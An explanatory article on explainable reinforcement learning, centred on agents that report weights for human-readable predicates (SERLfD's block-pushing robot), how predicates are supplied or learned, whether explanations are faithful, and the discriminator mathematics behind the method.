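# Explainable reinforcement learning: agents that state which high-level predicates drive their decisions

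## What does it mean for an agent to name the predicates behind its decisions?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on making the behaviour of reward-trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot, a game player or an insulin controller) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase them, without being told what to do in each situation. What it learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and a person can understand very little by reading them.

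Some researchers train agents to report which human-readable facts about a situation, such as "the block is in the yellow region", matter for the agents' decisions. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a method called Self-Explanation for Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations (SERLfD) to train simulated robots this way. One of the paper's test tasks is small enough to illustrate all the basic ideas.

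### A robot, a block and a ring

A robot arm stands at a table that holds a block, a ring and two square target regions, each about ten centimetres across, at fixed locations L1 and L2. One region is yellow and the other blue, with the arrangement chosen at random for each episode. The robot must push the block into the yellow region and the ring into the blue one.

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent receives at one moment. Here it lists the positions and orientations of the gripper, the ring, the block and the regions. An *action* is what the agent does next. In this task it consists of four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for the angle at which it turns. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is usually zero here. A push that brings an object closer to its target earns 100 times the distance gained, one object in its proper region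 earns 25, and both objects in place earn 50. The attempt fails if an object falls off the table or 50 steps go by. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in one attempt.

The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its *policy*, written π. A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, so the agent tries to maximise the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

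G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Zha and colleagues set it to 0.99, so the twentieth reward from now is multiplied by 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the block lies in the middle of the table and L2 is yellow, a competent robot's Q is higher for a nudge towards L2 than for a nudge towards L1. If the colours swap, the nudge towards L1 has the higher Q.

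People used a keyboard to give the robot 15 demonstrations, averaging 19 steps each. In one, a person might push the ring into L1, which happens to be blue, and the block into L2, which happens to be yellow. The demonstration is correct, but a learner could conclude from it that either the colours or the places matter. A robot that settles on the places will fail whenever the colours are swapped.

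### Predicates and the report

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about objects in a state. Its general form has an open slot, as in pushed(object). *Grounding* fills the slot with a particular thing, which gives pushed(block) or pushed(ring). A *predicate classifier* takes a state and returns the truth value of one grounded predicate. In the robot task, the classifiers are short hand-written rules. The predicate is_block_pushed is true once the block has moved more than three centimetres, and block_at_yellow is true if the block's coordinates fall inside the yellow square and its height has hardly changed. True is encoded as 1 and false as −1.

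A predicate-level report gives each of these statements a number that measures how relevant the predicate is to success in the current state. Zha and colleagues call this number a utility weight. The table shows a report for a moment when L2 is yellow, the block has just arrived there and the ring has not moved. It uses the task's ten actual predicates, with weights invented for illustration.

| Predicate | Truth value | Weight |
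|---|---|---|
| is_block_pushed | 1 | low |
| is_ring_pushed | −1 | low |
| block_at_yellow | 1 | high |
| block_at_blue | −1 | low |
| ring_at_yellow | −1 | low |
| ring_at_blue | −1 | high |
| block_at_L1 | −1 | low |
| block_at_L2 | 1 | low |
| ring_at_L1 | −1 | low |
| ring_at_L2 | −1 | low |

The two columns are independent. The block is at L2, but this fact has a low weight. ring_at_blue is still false, but it has a high weight because the agent has yet to do that part of the job.

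A saliency map would explain the same moment differently, by marking the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of heat maps that show a doctor which areas of an X-ray went into a diagnosis. For the robot, such a map might highlight the block and the square beneath it. It could not show whether the colour or the position matters, because the same pixels carry both.

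A summary of behaviour leaves the viewer to infer the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which uses the agent's Q values to find important states and then shows short sequences around them. A viewer could work out that the arm goes by colour after watching several such clips, with the colours swapped in some of them, but not from a single clip. With the predicate report, the viewer can read this reason immediately, provided that somebody has supplied the words for it and that the weights mean what they seem to mean.

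### Where such reports belong in the field

Researchers have no agreed way to classify explanations of reinforcement learning. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what each method explains and how. A method may explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action, and it may do so through forms such as decision trees, sets of rules, summaries, or measures of feature influence. A predicate report for one state explains an action, and a series of these reports along a trajectory explains a sequence.

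SERLfD is harder to classify by how it produces explanations. The literature often separates intrinsic explanations, where people can read the policy itself (as a list of rules, for example), from post-hoc ones, which a separate procedure produces after learning has ended. SERLfD's policy is an opaque neural network, so its explanations aren't intrinsic. They aren't purely post-hoc either, because the network that produces the weights trains alongside the policy and can feed its output into the policy.

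*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining an agent's recurring patterns of behaviour. It pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers that explain policies, 105 that explain actions and 11 that explain trajectories, with a handful on objectives and on the learning process. It found no method that lets a user point to a recurring pattern and ask for an explanation. In its example, a music service plays the same song in response to a tenth of all requests. Each single choice of the song is unremarkable and the policy as a whole works well, so only the repetition needs explaining.

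Rachum and colleagues call the missing problem behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning. They describe a behaviour as consisting of actions, recurring across episodes, coming in degrees and having a limited scope. They therefore represent it by a function m that takes a policy and returns a number, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the robot, one could collect observations in which the block lies mid-table and L2 is blue, and let m(π) be the average probability that the next push sends the block towards L2. A robot that follows colours would score near 0, and one that follows places would score near 1. The question "why does the robot follow places rather than colours?" then becomes "why is m(π) high?", and because m depends only on the policy's action probabilities, a researcher can often trace it back through the network by differentiation. Rachum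 and colleagues formulate the problem and work out how three existing methods could be adapted to it, but they do not implement an explanation method. Their measure would still be useful for predicate reports because it defines exactly which habit a report should account for.

### Explaining to oneself

The term "self-explanation" comes from educational psychology research, which Zha and colleagues cite as their inspiration. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) recounts an earlier study of eight college students who talked through worked examples in physics. The four who later solved problems better, with 82 per cent correct, had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the other four, who scored 46 per cent.

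That gap could simply mean that able students talk more. So Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. The prompted group improved more from a test before the reading to one after it. Later evidence is more mixed. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017), a meta-analysis of mathematics teaching, found small to moderate gains immediately after the prompts, but much more limited evidence that the gains last or occur in classrooms.

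These students explained physics, blood circulation and mathematics to themselves rather than explaining their own behavior, and their scores measure how well they understood the material. SERLfD uses "self-explanation" in the same sense. Zha and colleagues describe the weights as an interpretation of why a successful trajectory is successful. A reader who sees the phrase "the robot's self-explanation" will more likely expect to learn why the robot moved its arm, which is a different question.

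### Three things a high weight could mean

If a report gives block_at_yellow a high weight, a reader can interpret that weight in at least three ways, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

The predicate may be *success-relevant*, meaning that its value helps to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Checking this requires recorded trajectories and their outcomes, but not access to the agent's network. In the robot task, block_at_yellow qualifies because every success ends with the block in the yellow region and most failures presumably do not.

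It may instead be *decision-relevant*, a notion that comes from Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write "concept" for what is here a predicate, a function from states to 0 or 1. A predicate is decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions. Let g(s) be the list of truth values that a chosen set of predicates has in state s, and let π* be the optimal policy. The set preserves the right decisions if

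π*(s) ≠ π*(s′) implies g(s) ≠ g(s′)

for every pair of states. A stricter version demands that g also separate any two states whose Q values differ, even if the best action happens to be the same. Raman and colleagues turn the stricter version into a quantity. For each pair of states that the predicates cannot tell apart, they take the largest difference in Q over all actions; the worst such pair gives the abstraction error ε. An agent that sees only these predicates then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in return compared with the optimal policy. With γ at 0.99 that is 20,000 times ε, so the bound is more useful as a reason to prefer one set of predicates to another than as a forecast of the loss.

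Both versions depend on the task and its best policy, not on what a particular robot has learned. They also depend on which other predicates are in the set. For example, the block could be at L2 in two states, one where L2 is yellow and one where it is blue. The robot should turn to the ring in the first state and push the block out again in the second. If the set contains only place predicates and block_at_yellow, then block_at_yellow is indispensable here. If the set also contains block_at_blue, block_at_yellow becomes redundant, because either colour predicate separates the two states.

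The robot task shows that a predicate's link to success can differ greatly from its usefulness for decisions. An eleventh predicate, block_off_table, would mark failure perfectly because the attempt ends when the block falls, but no decision would remain for it to inform. A twelfth, yellow_is_L1, would state how the colours are laid out in the episode. If the robot succeeds equally often under both layouts, this predicate taken alone is uncorrelated with success, yet the robot needs the information to choose its first push. The original ten predicates do not contain it. At the start, with block and ring outside both regions, all ten are false under either layout, although the right push differs. Zha and colleagues' robot can still choose correctly because its policy also receives the raw positions of the coloured regions.

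On the third reading, a predicate is *decision-driving* if changing the agent's internal value for it changes the agent's action. Suppose one robot has learned colours and another has learned places. In an episode where L2 is yellow, both push the block to L2 and the ring to L1, and both succeed. The same report, with a high weight on block_at_yellow, would fit both robots' observable behaviour. But it would give a false account of why the robot that learned places moved its arm, even though the colour is relevant to success and to the right decision.

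*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes the same point with a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. Agent A uses only the direction. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Both turn right every time they see the whole sign, and they differ only when part of it is hidden. If they see the distance alone, A turns at random and B still turns right. Shapley values average how much each piece of information changes the probability of an action over every order in which the pieces could arrive. For A, the direction gets a value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0, while for B each gets 0.25.

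Their car example also shows that a feature can drive a decision without affecting the outcome. The left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign changes which way the car turns but not how far it travels. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often failed to distinguish between behaviour, outcomes and predictions of outcomes, and some of the resulting explanations were misleading or incorrect.

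The same confusion can arise with the published robot reports. In a simpler version of the task with fixed colours, one trained agent gave block_at_yellow the higher weight and pushed the block first, while another gave ring_at_blue the higher weight and began with the ring. Zha and colleagues take the weights to have guided the behaviour. That may be right, but the network that produces the weights also learns from the agent's own attempts, so a habit of starting with the ring could have shaped the weights instead. Telling these two explanations apart would require an *intervention*, which means setting one variable by hand, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the arm behaves differently. Tests of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the behaviour, are often based on this idea.

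In the full task, both agents mostly weighted colours above places, as they should. But late in one attempt, when the block was already in the yellow region, one agent ranked ring_at_L1 above ring_at_blue. Zha and colleagues call the difference inconsequential at that point, because only one region was still free and both predicates referred to it. They are right that it didn't matter for completing that attempt, but the two predicates are different explanations of what the arm was following, and they would send the ring to different places in an episode with the colours reversed.

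## Where do the predicates come from?

The robot could rank ring_at_L1 above ring_at_blue only because a person had put both predicates into its vocabulary. Every predicate needs a name and a classifier. People can supply both, supply only the name and let the system learn the classifier, or leave both to the system. The less they supply, the harder it is to be sure the name describes what the classifier detects.

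### Hand-written rules

Zha and colleagues supply both the predicates and the geometric rules that detect them. An object counts as pushed after it has moved more than 0.03 metres, and as in a region if it lies inside the 0.1-metre square and its height has changed by no more than 0.075 metres. The colour and place predicates share this second test, so when L2 is yellow, block_at_yellow and block_at_L2 refer to the same area of the table. More precise detectors therefore could not remove the ambiguity in the demonstrations.

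The detectors read exact positions from PyBullet, the physics simulator used for the robot. A real robot would have to estimate them with a camera and tracking software, which Zha and colleagues acknowledge would add noise. If the tracker's estimate is off by two centimetres when a block is near the edge of a ten-centimetre square, block_at_yellow can change even though the block hasn't moved.

Zha and colleagues intend a robotics expert to write the vocabulary once for a whole domain, after which people without that expertise show the robot particular tasks. The same ten predicates would also serve for a task in which the places matter and the colours don't. This division of labour looks less clean in their hardest domain, where the robot must push a block or a cylinder into the right coloured region and, if the object started on the left side of the table, also remove a black cover from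 it. The 20 predicates for this domain include is_cube_initially_on_left. The task depends on that condition, and it is hard to see why an expert would have listed it without the task in mind.

### Learning a classifier from answers

Some predicates are easy to name but tedious to program. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, Li and Silver (2023) give a simulated robot the names of its predicates, one true and one false example of each, and 50 demonstrations per environment. The robot then learns a classifier for each predicate by asking an expert questions such as "Is block 1 on block 2?"

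Each classifier is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights. Where the labels leave room for several interpretations, the networks tend to disagree. If p is the average probability they give to a grounded predicate being true, the robot's uncertainty about it is the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. The robot asks about every grounded predicate whose entropy exceeds 0.05, so it stays silent only when the ensemble is about 99 per cent sure or more.

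The robot also has to reach states worth asking about. In one environment, the predicate Covers is true when a block completely covers a target, and the doubtful cases are partial overlaps. No episode starts with a partial overlap, so the robot must create one by picking up a block and putting it down partly over a target. To find such states, it simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the entropy of all the grounded predicates along each one, and carries out the sequence with the highest total.

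In three environments, this robot solved about as many test tasks as one that asked about everything at every step, and it asked far fewer questions. Most of its questions concerned predicates that relate the positions of two objects. Covers accounted for 84 per cent of its questions in the first environment, whereas LightOn, which depends on a single number, accounted for under 2 per cent in another. The main experiments made the task easier for the robot, since a script answered every question correctly and the robot could plan with an exact simulator of its surroundings. Li and Silver also note that the expert's predicates may be insufficient or unhelpful, and their robot cannot add or drop any.

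A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, can take over the labelling. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to produce masks, which mark the pixels of a robot's camera image that belong to the object that matters, such as the handle of a microwave door. The method then counts the pixels in each mask to derive a predicate for whether the object is visible. Because the masks contain errors, the policy learns to reproduce them from the image as a side task instead of receiving them as input. It earns extra reward in states where it reproduces them badly, which draws it towards views of the object that it has not yet learned. In four of five simulated tasks, this worked better than feeding the masks straight into the policy. That is a good reason to treat a model's labels as hints that may be wrong, though the comparison used masks rather than yes-or-no answers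 and gives no error rate for such answers.

### Learning what "left of" means by playing

A fixed label can also be wrong because the same word needs different classifiers in different Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder is useful only on the platform where the ladder stands. In *Seaquest*, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In *Skiing*, the player has to know whether a flag is to the left or right before reaching it.

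In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns these differences while it learns to play. Part of its policy consists of logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each spatial predicate, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Shindo and colleagues call learning this function "grounding", a word that can also mean filling a predicate's slot with an object.

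Reward alone doesn't tie the function to its name. If the networks for "left" and "right" swapped roles, nothing in the game would correct them as long as the policy still worked. So a large language model first writes a generic version of each predicate as a piece of Python code, and training penalises the agent's version for departing from it. The agent minimises

L = L_RL + c(1 − κt/T) L_align

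where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_align measures the disagreement between the two versions over a 49 × 49 grid of possible distances. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step and T the last one. With κ = 1 the penalty fades to zero by the end of training, and with κ = 0 it stays constant.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the rule-based part alone, in simplified games without enemies. The table gives the average scores in two of them.

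| Source of the predicate classifiers | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3683 | 983 |
| Written by a language model and left fixed | 910–1112 | 559–783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward and a language model's version | 3540–3625 | 874–981 |

The agent needed both sources of information in *Kangaroo*, but in *Seaquest* it did almost as well with reward alone. A good score in *Seaquest* is therefore not evidence that the predicates mean what their names suggest.

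In the full games, a higher score did not always mean that an agent was better at achieving the game's goal. In *Kangaroo*, the best agent with learned predicates had the highest score but reached the goal 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert-written predicates. In *Seaquest*, the agent with expert-written predicates had the highest score but never completed a rescue of the divers, while an agent with learned predicates completed about one per episode. GRAIL automates only the classifiers, so people or language models still supply the list of predicates and the rules that use them, and a separate program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory.

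### Proposing many predicates and keeping a few

In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the system also names the predicates itself. A simulated robot starts with motor skills, such as picking up a jug or switching on a coffee machine, and with the predicates needed to state its goals, but it has to discover when each skill will work.

A vision-language model proposes candidate predicates, each with a name and a short Python program. The program for Holding, for example, returns false if the gripper's fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries a vision-language model about whether the robot is holding that block. The model proposes new candidates in response to three kinds of prompt. In the first, it sees states in which a skill succeeded and states in which it failed, and identifies what distinguishes them. In the second, it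 sees the scene before and after a successful action and identifies what changed. In the third, it suggests logical extensions of existing predicates, such as Clear(x), which is true when nothing stands on x.

Many candidates are useless, so the system has to choose a subset. Early in training it may not have completed a single task, and it therefore scores a set of predicates by how well they predict whether individual skills will work:

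1. The system records every attempt to use a skill, with the state and the outcome.
2. It translates each recorded state into the truth values of the candidate set.
3. For each skill it learns preconditions, the predicates that must hold before the robot uses the skill.
4. It counts a successful attempt as correct if the preconditions would have allowed it, and a failed attempt as correct if they would have ruled it out.
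5. It takes the fraction of correct cases and subtracts a small penalty α for each predicate in the set.

With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the score of a set Ψ with |Ψ| members is

J(Ψ) = (correct cases / all cases) − α|Ψ|

In an invented example, the robot tries ten times to switch on the coffee machine, and α is 0.01. It succeeds the four times the jug is in the machine and fails the six times it isn't. If the set contains only CupFilled, which is false in all ten states, no precondition can separate the successes from the failures. The model allows all ten attempts, gets four right and scores 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39. With JugInMachine added, the model gets all ten right and scores 0.98. Adding GripperOpen as well doesn't improve the predictions, and it lowers the score to 0.97.

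A greedy search starts from the goal predicates, adds one candidate at a time and returns the best set it has found. Once the system has collected enough successful plans, it switches to an older scoring function that also rewards fast planning. In one run in the coffee environment, the search kept 9 of 46 candidates, and the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds. Liang and colleagues report nearly perfect success rates across five simulated environments, where the test tasks had more objects than the training tasks. A planner with hand-designed predicates had similar success rates. A version limited to stored object features, without questions about images, could not reliably tell whether the jug was in the machine.

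Like SERLfD, the method searches for predicates that separate success from failure, but it compares single uses of a skill rather than whole trajectories. Its planner uses the preconditions directly, so a selected predicate can change the plan, whereas SERLfD's utility weights are not guaranteed to affect the agent's decisions.

VisualPredicator assumes that the world changes only when the robot acts. Water in a kettle goes on heating after the robot has turned away, and Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, extend the approach to such delayed effects. A language model again proposes predicates, this time from recorded trajectories. The system then looks for the subset Ψ that maximises

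p(data | processes) × p(processes) × p(Ψ)

The first factor is high if the causal processes that these predicates can express make the observed events probable. The other two are higher for simpler processes and fewer predicates. Scoring every subset from scratch would take too long, so the system learns the processes once, with all the candidates, and reuses them as it adds predicates one by one.

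After one or two training tasks with a demonstration each, plus a few rounds of practice, the robot solved nearly all test tasks in three simulated environments and over 80 per cent in the other two. In two of the five environments, it beat a model with hand-designed predicates. Liang and colleagues credit this to better estimates of how long effects take, so the result isn't evidence that the invented predicates were better than the hand-designed ones.

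### Predicates from failures

Both systems depend on a pretrained model to propose the right candidate. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra et al., 2026) describes a robot that instead derives new predicates from its own failures. In the main example, the robot tries to pick up a hammer and collides with a half-closed drawer. It then uses reinforcement learning to learn a recovery skill, pulling the drawer. The skill succeeds if it reaches a state from which the robot's existing planner can finish the task. The robot then searches for a predicate that explains when the new skill is needed, so that next time it can plan to open the drawer before reaching in.

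This system faces the same ambiguity as the block-pushing robot. After a few recoveries, IsOpen and HammerInOpenDrawer explain the data equally well, because every open drawer so far has had a hammer in it. But HammerInOpenDrawer would be useless for putting something into an empty drawer. The system therefore generates new practice situations in simulation by moving the drawer relative to other objects, which can produce an open, empty drawer where only IsOpen is true.

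With this extra data, the robot succeeded in about 70 per cent of new tasks, averaged over four simulated environments. Li and colleagues also trained a version on the same number of trajectories, all taken from the original recoveries. In the first stage of training, its success rate was 10 to 36 percentage points lower because its data covered less varied situations.

People still provide the initial skills and predicates, along with a sequence of training tasks designed to cause failures. The system must also be able to detect a failure and identify the object responsible.

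### Missing, unreliable and irrelevant predicates

A report can look complete even when its vocabulary lacks the right predicate. In the simplest version of the block-pushing task, Zha and colleagues kept the colours fixed and supplied six predicates, none of which mentions L1 or L2. A robot that had learned to push the block to certain coordinates would succeed every time, but its report could describe that behaviour only in terms of colour, and readers could not tell from the report that a predicate was missing.

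An invented vocabulary can also have gaps. In one of ExoPredicator's environments, water spills if the tap runs with no jug beneath it or with a jug that is already full. The system learned the first condition but not the second, which partly explains why it failed some tasks in that environment.

Unreliable detectors can make even the right predicate useless. Liang and colleagues built an environment in which some blocks are too heavy to lift, and at first made the light and heavy blocks out of different materials. The vision-language model proposed the sensible predicates IsWood and IsMetal but could not apply them consistently to the simulated images. Black and white blocks did not solve the problem either, so the researchers finally used red and green ones. In the coffee environment, they had to supply the predicate for a filled jug themselves. The selection score usually discards an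 unreliable predicate, which protects the planner but removes the true reason from the vocabulary.

Irrelevant predicates do harm when they happen to be true in every successful example. In the coffee environment, a robot that has practised with one cup always pours soon after the jug has been in the machine. Under an older learning rule, everything the successes share becomes a precondition, so the robot learns that the jug must be in the machine before each pour. With several cups, it keeps returning the jug to the machine between pours, its plans become almost twice as long, and it eventually fails. VisualPredicator avoids this by preferring the shortest precondition that still rules out the failures.

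SERLfD relies on its learned weights to reduce the influence of irrelevant predicates. Zha and colleagues discuss larger vocabularies by pointing to their three robot domains, which have 6, 10 and 20 predicates. The tasks also become harder and the objects change from one domain to the next, so these results cannot show how much the irrelevant predicates alone hurt performance.

### Names that do not match

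In some of Shindo and colleagues' *Kangaroo* agents, left_of_ladder responded to a ladder on a different platform. In others, on_ladder was biased toward the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. These errors typically appeared when the penalty for departing from the language model's version of the predicates was too weak.

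A stronger penalty would not fully solve the problem. The agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the generic versions, since a useful "left of" in *Kangaroo* has to account for platforms. The size of a change therefore doesn't indicate whether it is a sensible adaptation or a mistake. Shindo and colleagues found the mistakes by drawing and inspecting maps of where each predicate was true.

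A predicate can also lose its meaning after the system has learned it correctly. The robot that learns from failures may nudge a drawer while pushing a block aside, which produces drawer positions missing from the training data for its IsOpen classifier. Li and colleagues call the resulting errors "semantic drift" and retrain the old classifiers whenever the robot acquires a new skill. Without this retraining, success on new tasks in a block-stacking environment fell from 84 to 47 per cent. The classifier was also never given a label for "open". It learned whatever distinction helped with planning, which a person describes as IsOpen.

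A predicate whose name doesn't match what it detects can mislead people even when it drives the agent's decision. For example, an agent might follow the rule "go right if left_of_ladder" when left_of_ladder responds to the wrong ladder. The rule accurately describes what the agent computed, but a person who reads it will form a false belief about where the kangaroo was standing.

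## How can an agent learn which predicates matter by comparing successes with failures?

Even with a good vocabulary and reliable detectors, an agent still has to learn which predicates matter for its task. A demonstration may not show which ones do, because a single push can make both block_at_yellow and block_at_L1 true. SERLfD trains a network to weight the predicates so that their weighted sum helps separate successful attempts from failed ones.

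### Ambiguous demonstrations

Zha and colleagues call a demonstration ambiguous if it fits more than one interpretation of the task, and such a demonstration can still earn the highest possible reward. In one of their examples, a person guides a robot to carry a red mug to someone on one side of a table and a blue mug to someone on the other. The robot could conclude that the red mug belongs to the first person or that it belongs on that side of the table. If the two people swapped seats, a robot that had learned the second rule would give each of them the wrong mug.

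Demonstrations can also be ambiguous about timing. In one version of *Pac-Man*, the player has to eat a power pellet and then eat all the ghosts before the pellet wears off. In the demonstrations, the player rushes to eat the pellet when a ghost happens to be near. A learner could learn to always eat the pellet early, although the better strategy is to wait until a ghost approaches.

Several demonstrations together can be less ambiguous than any one of them. If the colours changed places at random between the 15 block-pushing demonstrations, as they do between the robot's own episodes, the chance that all 15 had the same layout was 1 in 16,384. The block would always end up in the yellow region but only about half the time in L1. The data would then already contain evidence that colour matters, but an ordinary learner receives it as positions and movements, and nothing directs the learner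 to the predicate that stays constant. Failures add a different kind of evidence, such as an attempt in which the robot pushes the block into L1 while L1 is blue.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

SERLfD adapts its training method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is given a reward function and searches for a good policy.

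The problem has no unique answer, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Many policies can account for the same demonstrations, and many reward functions can account for the same policy. A common way to choose among the policies is to assume that the demonstrator usually, but not always, takes the better course. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

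p(τ) ∝ exp(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

so a trajectory whose return is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. To turn these proportions into probabilities, however, it would have to add up the exponentials for every possible trajectory, which is rarely feasible.

Adversarial methods avoid that sum by training two components against each other. An agent makes its own attempts at the task, and a *discriminator* learns to tell the agent's steps from the demonstrator's. In the method of Fu and colleagues, the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

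D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. Training repeats three operations:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the agent's steps and the demonstrator's.
3. The agent improves its policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

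With the formula for D above, that reward equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The agent earns more for steps that resemble the demonstrator's, so its attempts become harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. At the ideal end point of training, f(s,a) equals the log of the demonstrator's probability of taking action a. An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning, uses a discriminator without this form. The agent still learns to imitate, but the discriminator ends up returning 0.5 for every step, so it doesn't provide a reward function.

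Fu and colleagues also split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, g is the inferred reward and h is a separate learned function of the state. If the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, they prove under some further conditions that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the *optimal value function* V*, each up to a constant. V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy.

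### How SERLfD changes the discriminator

In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, everything the agent does counts as a negative example. Even if the agent puts the block and the ring in the correct regions, the discriminator learns to label those steps as the agent's. This is reasonable when the agent has no task reward and can only imitate.

The robot in SERLfD has a task reward, which shows whether an attempt succeeded. Zha and colleagues therefore train the discriminator to separate the demonstrations and the robot's own successes from its failures.

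They also make the discriminator depend on predicates. A neural network called SE-Net (for "self-explanation network") takes the state and produces one utility weight for each of the N predicates:

u = (u₁, u₂, …, u_N) = SE-Net(s)

The predicate classifiers supply the truth values p₁ to p_N, each +1 or −1. The weighted sum is the state's score:

h(s) = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_N p_N

A state has a high score if its heavily weighted predicates are true. The *shaped reward* for a step from s to s′ is the task reward r plus the change in score:

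r̂ = r + h(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator turns this number into an estimated probability that the step came from a successful attempt:

D = exp(r̂) / (exp(r̂) + π(a|s))

SE-Net then learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

L = mean over successful steps of (−log D) + mean over failed steps of (−log(1 − D))

The loss is small when D is close to 1 for successful steps and close to 0 for failed ones, and large when D is confidently wrong. The network is never given the correct weights, so they change only because they affect the score, which affects D and therefore the loss.

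Zha and colleagues encode a false predicate as −1 because this worked better than 0 in their tests. This may be because a false predicate encoded as 0 would add nothing to the score in the formula for h, whatever its weight, so the loss could not correct that weight in any state where the predicate is false. In the block-pushing task, this would apply to all ten predicates at the start of an episode.

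SERLfD's shaped reward has the same form as f in Fu and colleagues' method, with the known task reward in place of the inferred reward g and with γ set to 1. However, the proof that h approaches the optimal value function in their method does not apply to SERLfD, because the formula for D assumes that the negative examples come from the policy π in its denominator. SERLfD's negative examples come from random actions and many earlier versions of the policy, and they include only failed attempts.

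The difference is easiest to see in the value of r̂ that would make the discriminator ideal. If p_S(s,a) and p_F(s,a) are the frequencies of a step in the successful and the failed data, and training draws equally from both, that value is

r̂ = log π(a|s) + log(p_S(s,a) / p_F(s,a))

When the negative examples come from π itself, π is also a factor of p_F and cancels out. In SERLfD, π generally does not cancel, so D partly reflects how often the current policy takes an action. For a step with r̂ = 0, D is 0.67 if π(a|s) is 0.5 and 0.53 if π(a|s) is 0.9, even if the step is equally common in successes and failures.

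It is unclear what π(a|s) should be for TD3, one of the two learning algorithms used on the robot. The other, soft actor-critic, draws its actions from a probability distribution, which gives π(a|s) directly. TD3 selects a single action for each state and adds random noise during training. The noise distribution could supply a value, but Zha and colleagues do not specify whether they used it.

### A worked example

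In an example with only two predicates, block_at_yellow and block_at_L1, we can compare the candidate weights (0.8, 0.1), which emphasise colour, with (0.1, 0.8), which emphasise location. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the weights are the same in every state, the task reward is zero and π(a|s) is 0.5.

In a successful attempt, the robot pushes the block into L1, which is yellow, and both predicates change from −1 to +1. With the colour weights, the score goes from −0.9 to 0.9, so the shaped reward is 1.8 and

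D = e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.92

The location weights have the same sum and give the same result. This success cannot help the network choose between colour and location.

In a failed attempt, the robot pushes the block into L1 while L1 is blue. Only block_at_L1 changes, from −1 to +1. With the colour weights, the score goes from −0.9 to −0.7, the shaped reward is 0.2 and D is about 0.71. With the location weights, the score goes from −0.9 to 0.7, the shaped reward is 1.6 and D is about 0.91. Since the attempt failed, a lower D is better.

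Adding the losses for the two steps gives 0.08 + 1.24 = 1.32 for the colour weights and 0.08 + 2.39 = 2.47 for the location weights. Training therefore moves the network towards the colour weights.

The table adds two more kinds of step to show which experiences are informative.

| Step | Attempt | Predicates that become true | D with colour weights | D with location weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
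| Block enters L1, which is yellow | Success | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block enters L1, which is blue | Failure | block_at_L1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Block enters L2, which is yellow | Success | block_at_yellow | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Block stays outside both regions | Failure | Neither | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In this example, a robot that fails by waving its arm in the air can't learn whether colour or location matters by comparing those failures with its successes. It needs failures in which the wrong predicate became true, or successes under the other colour layout.

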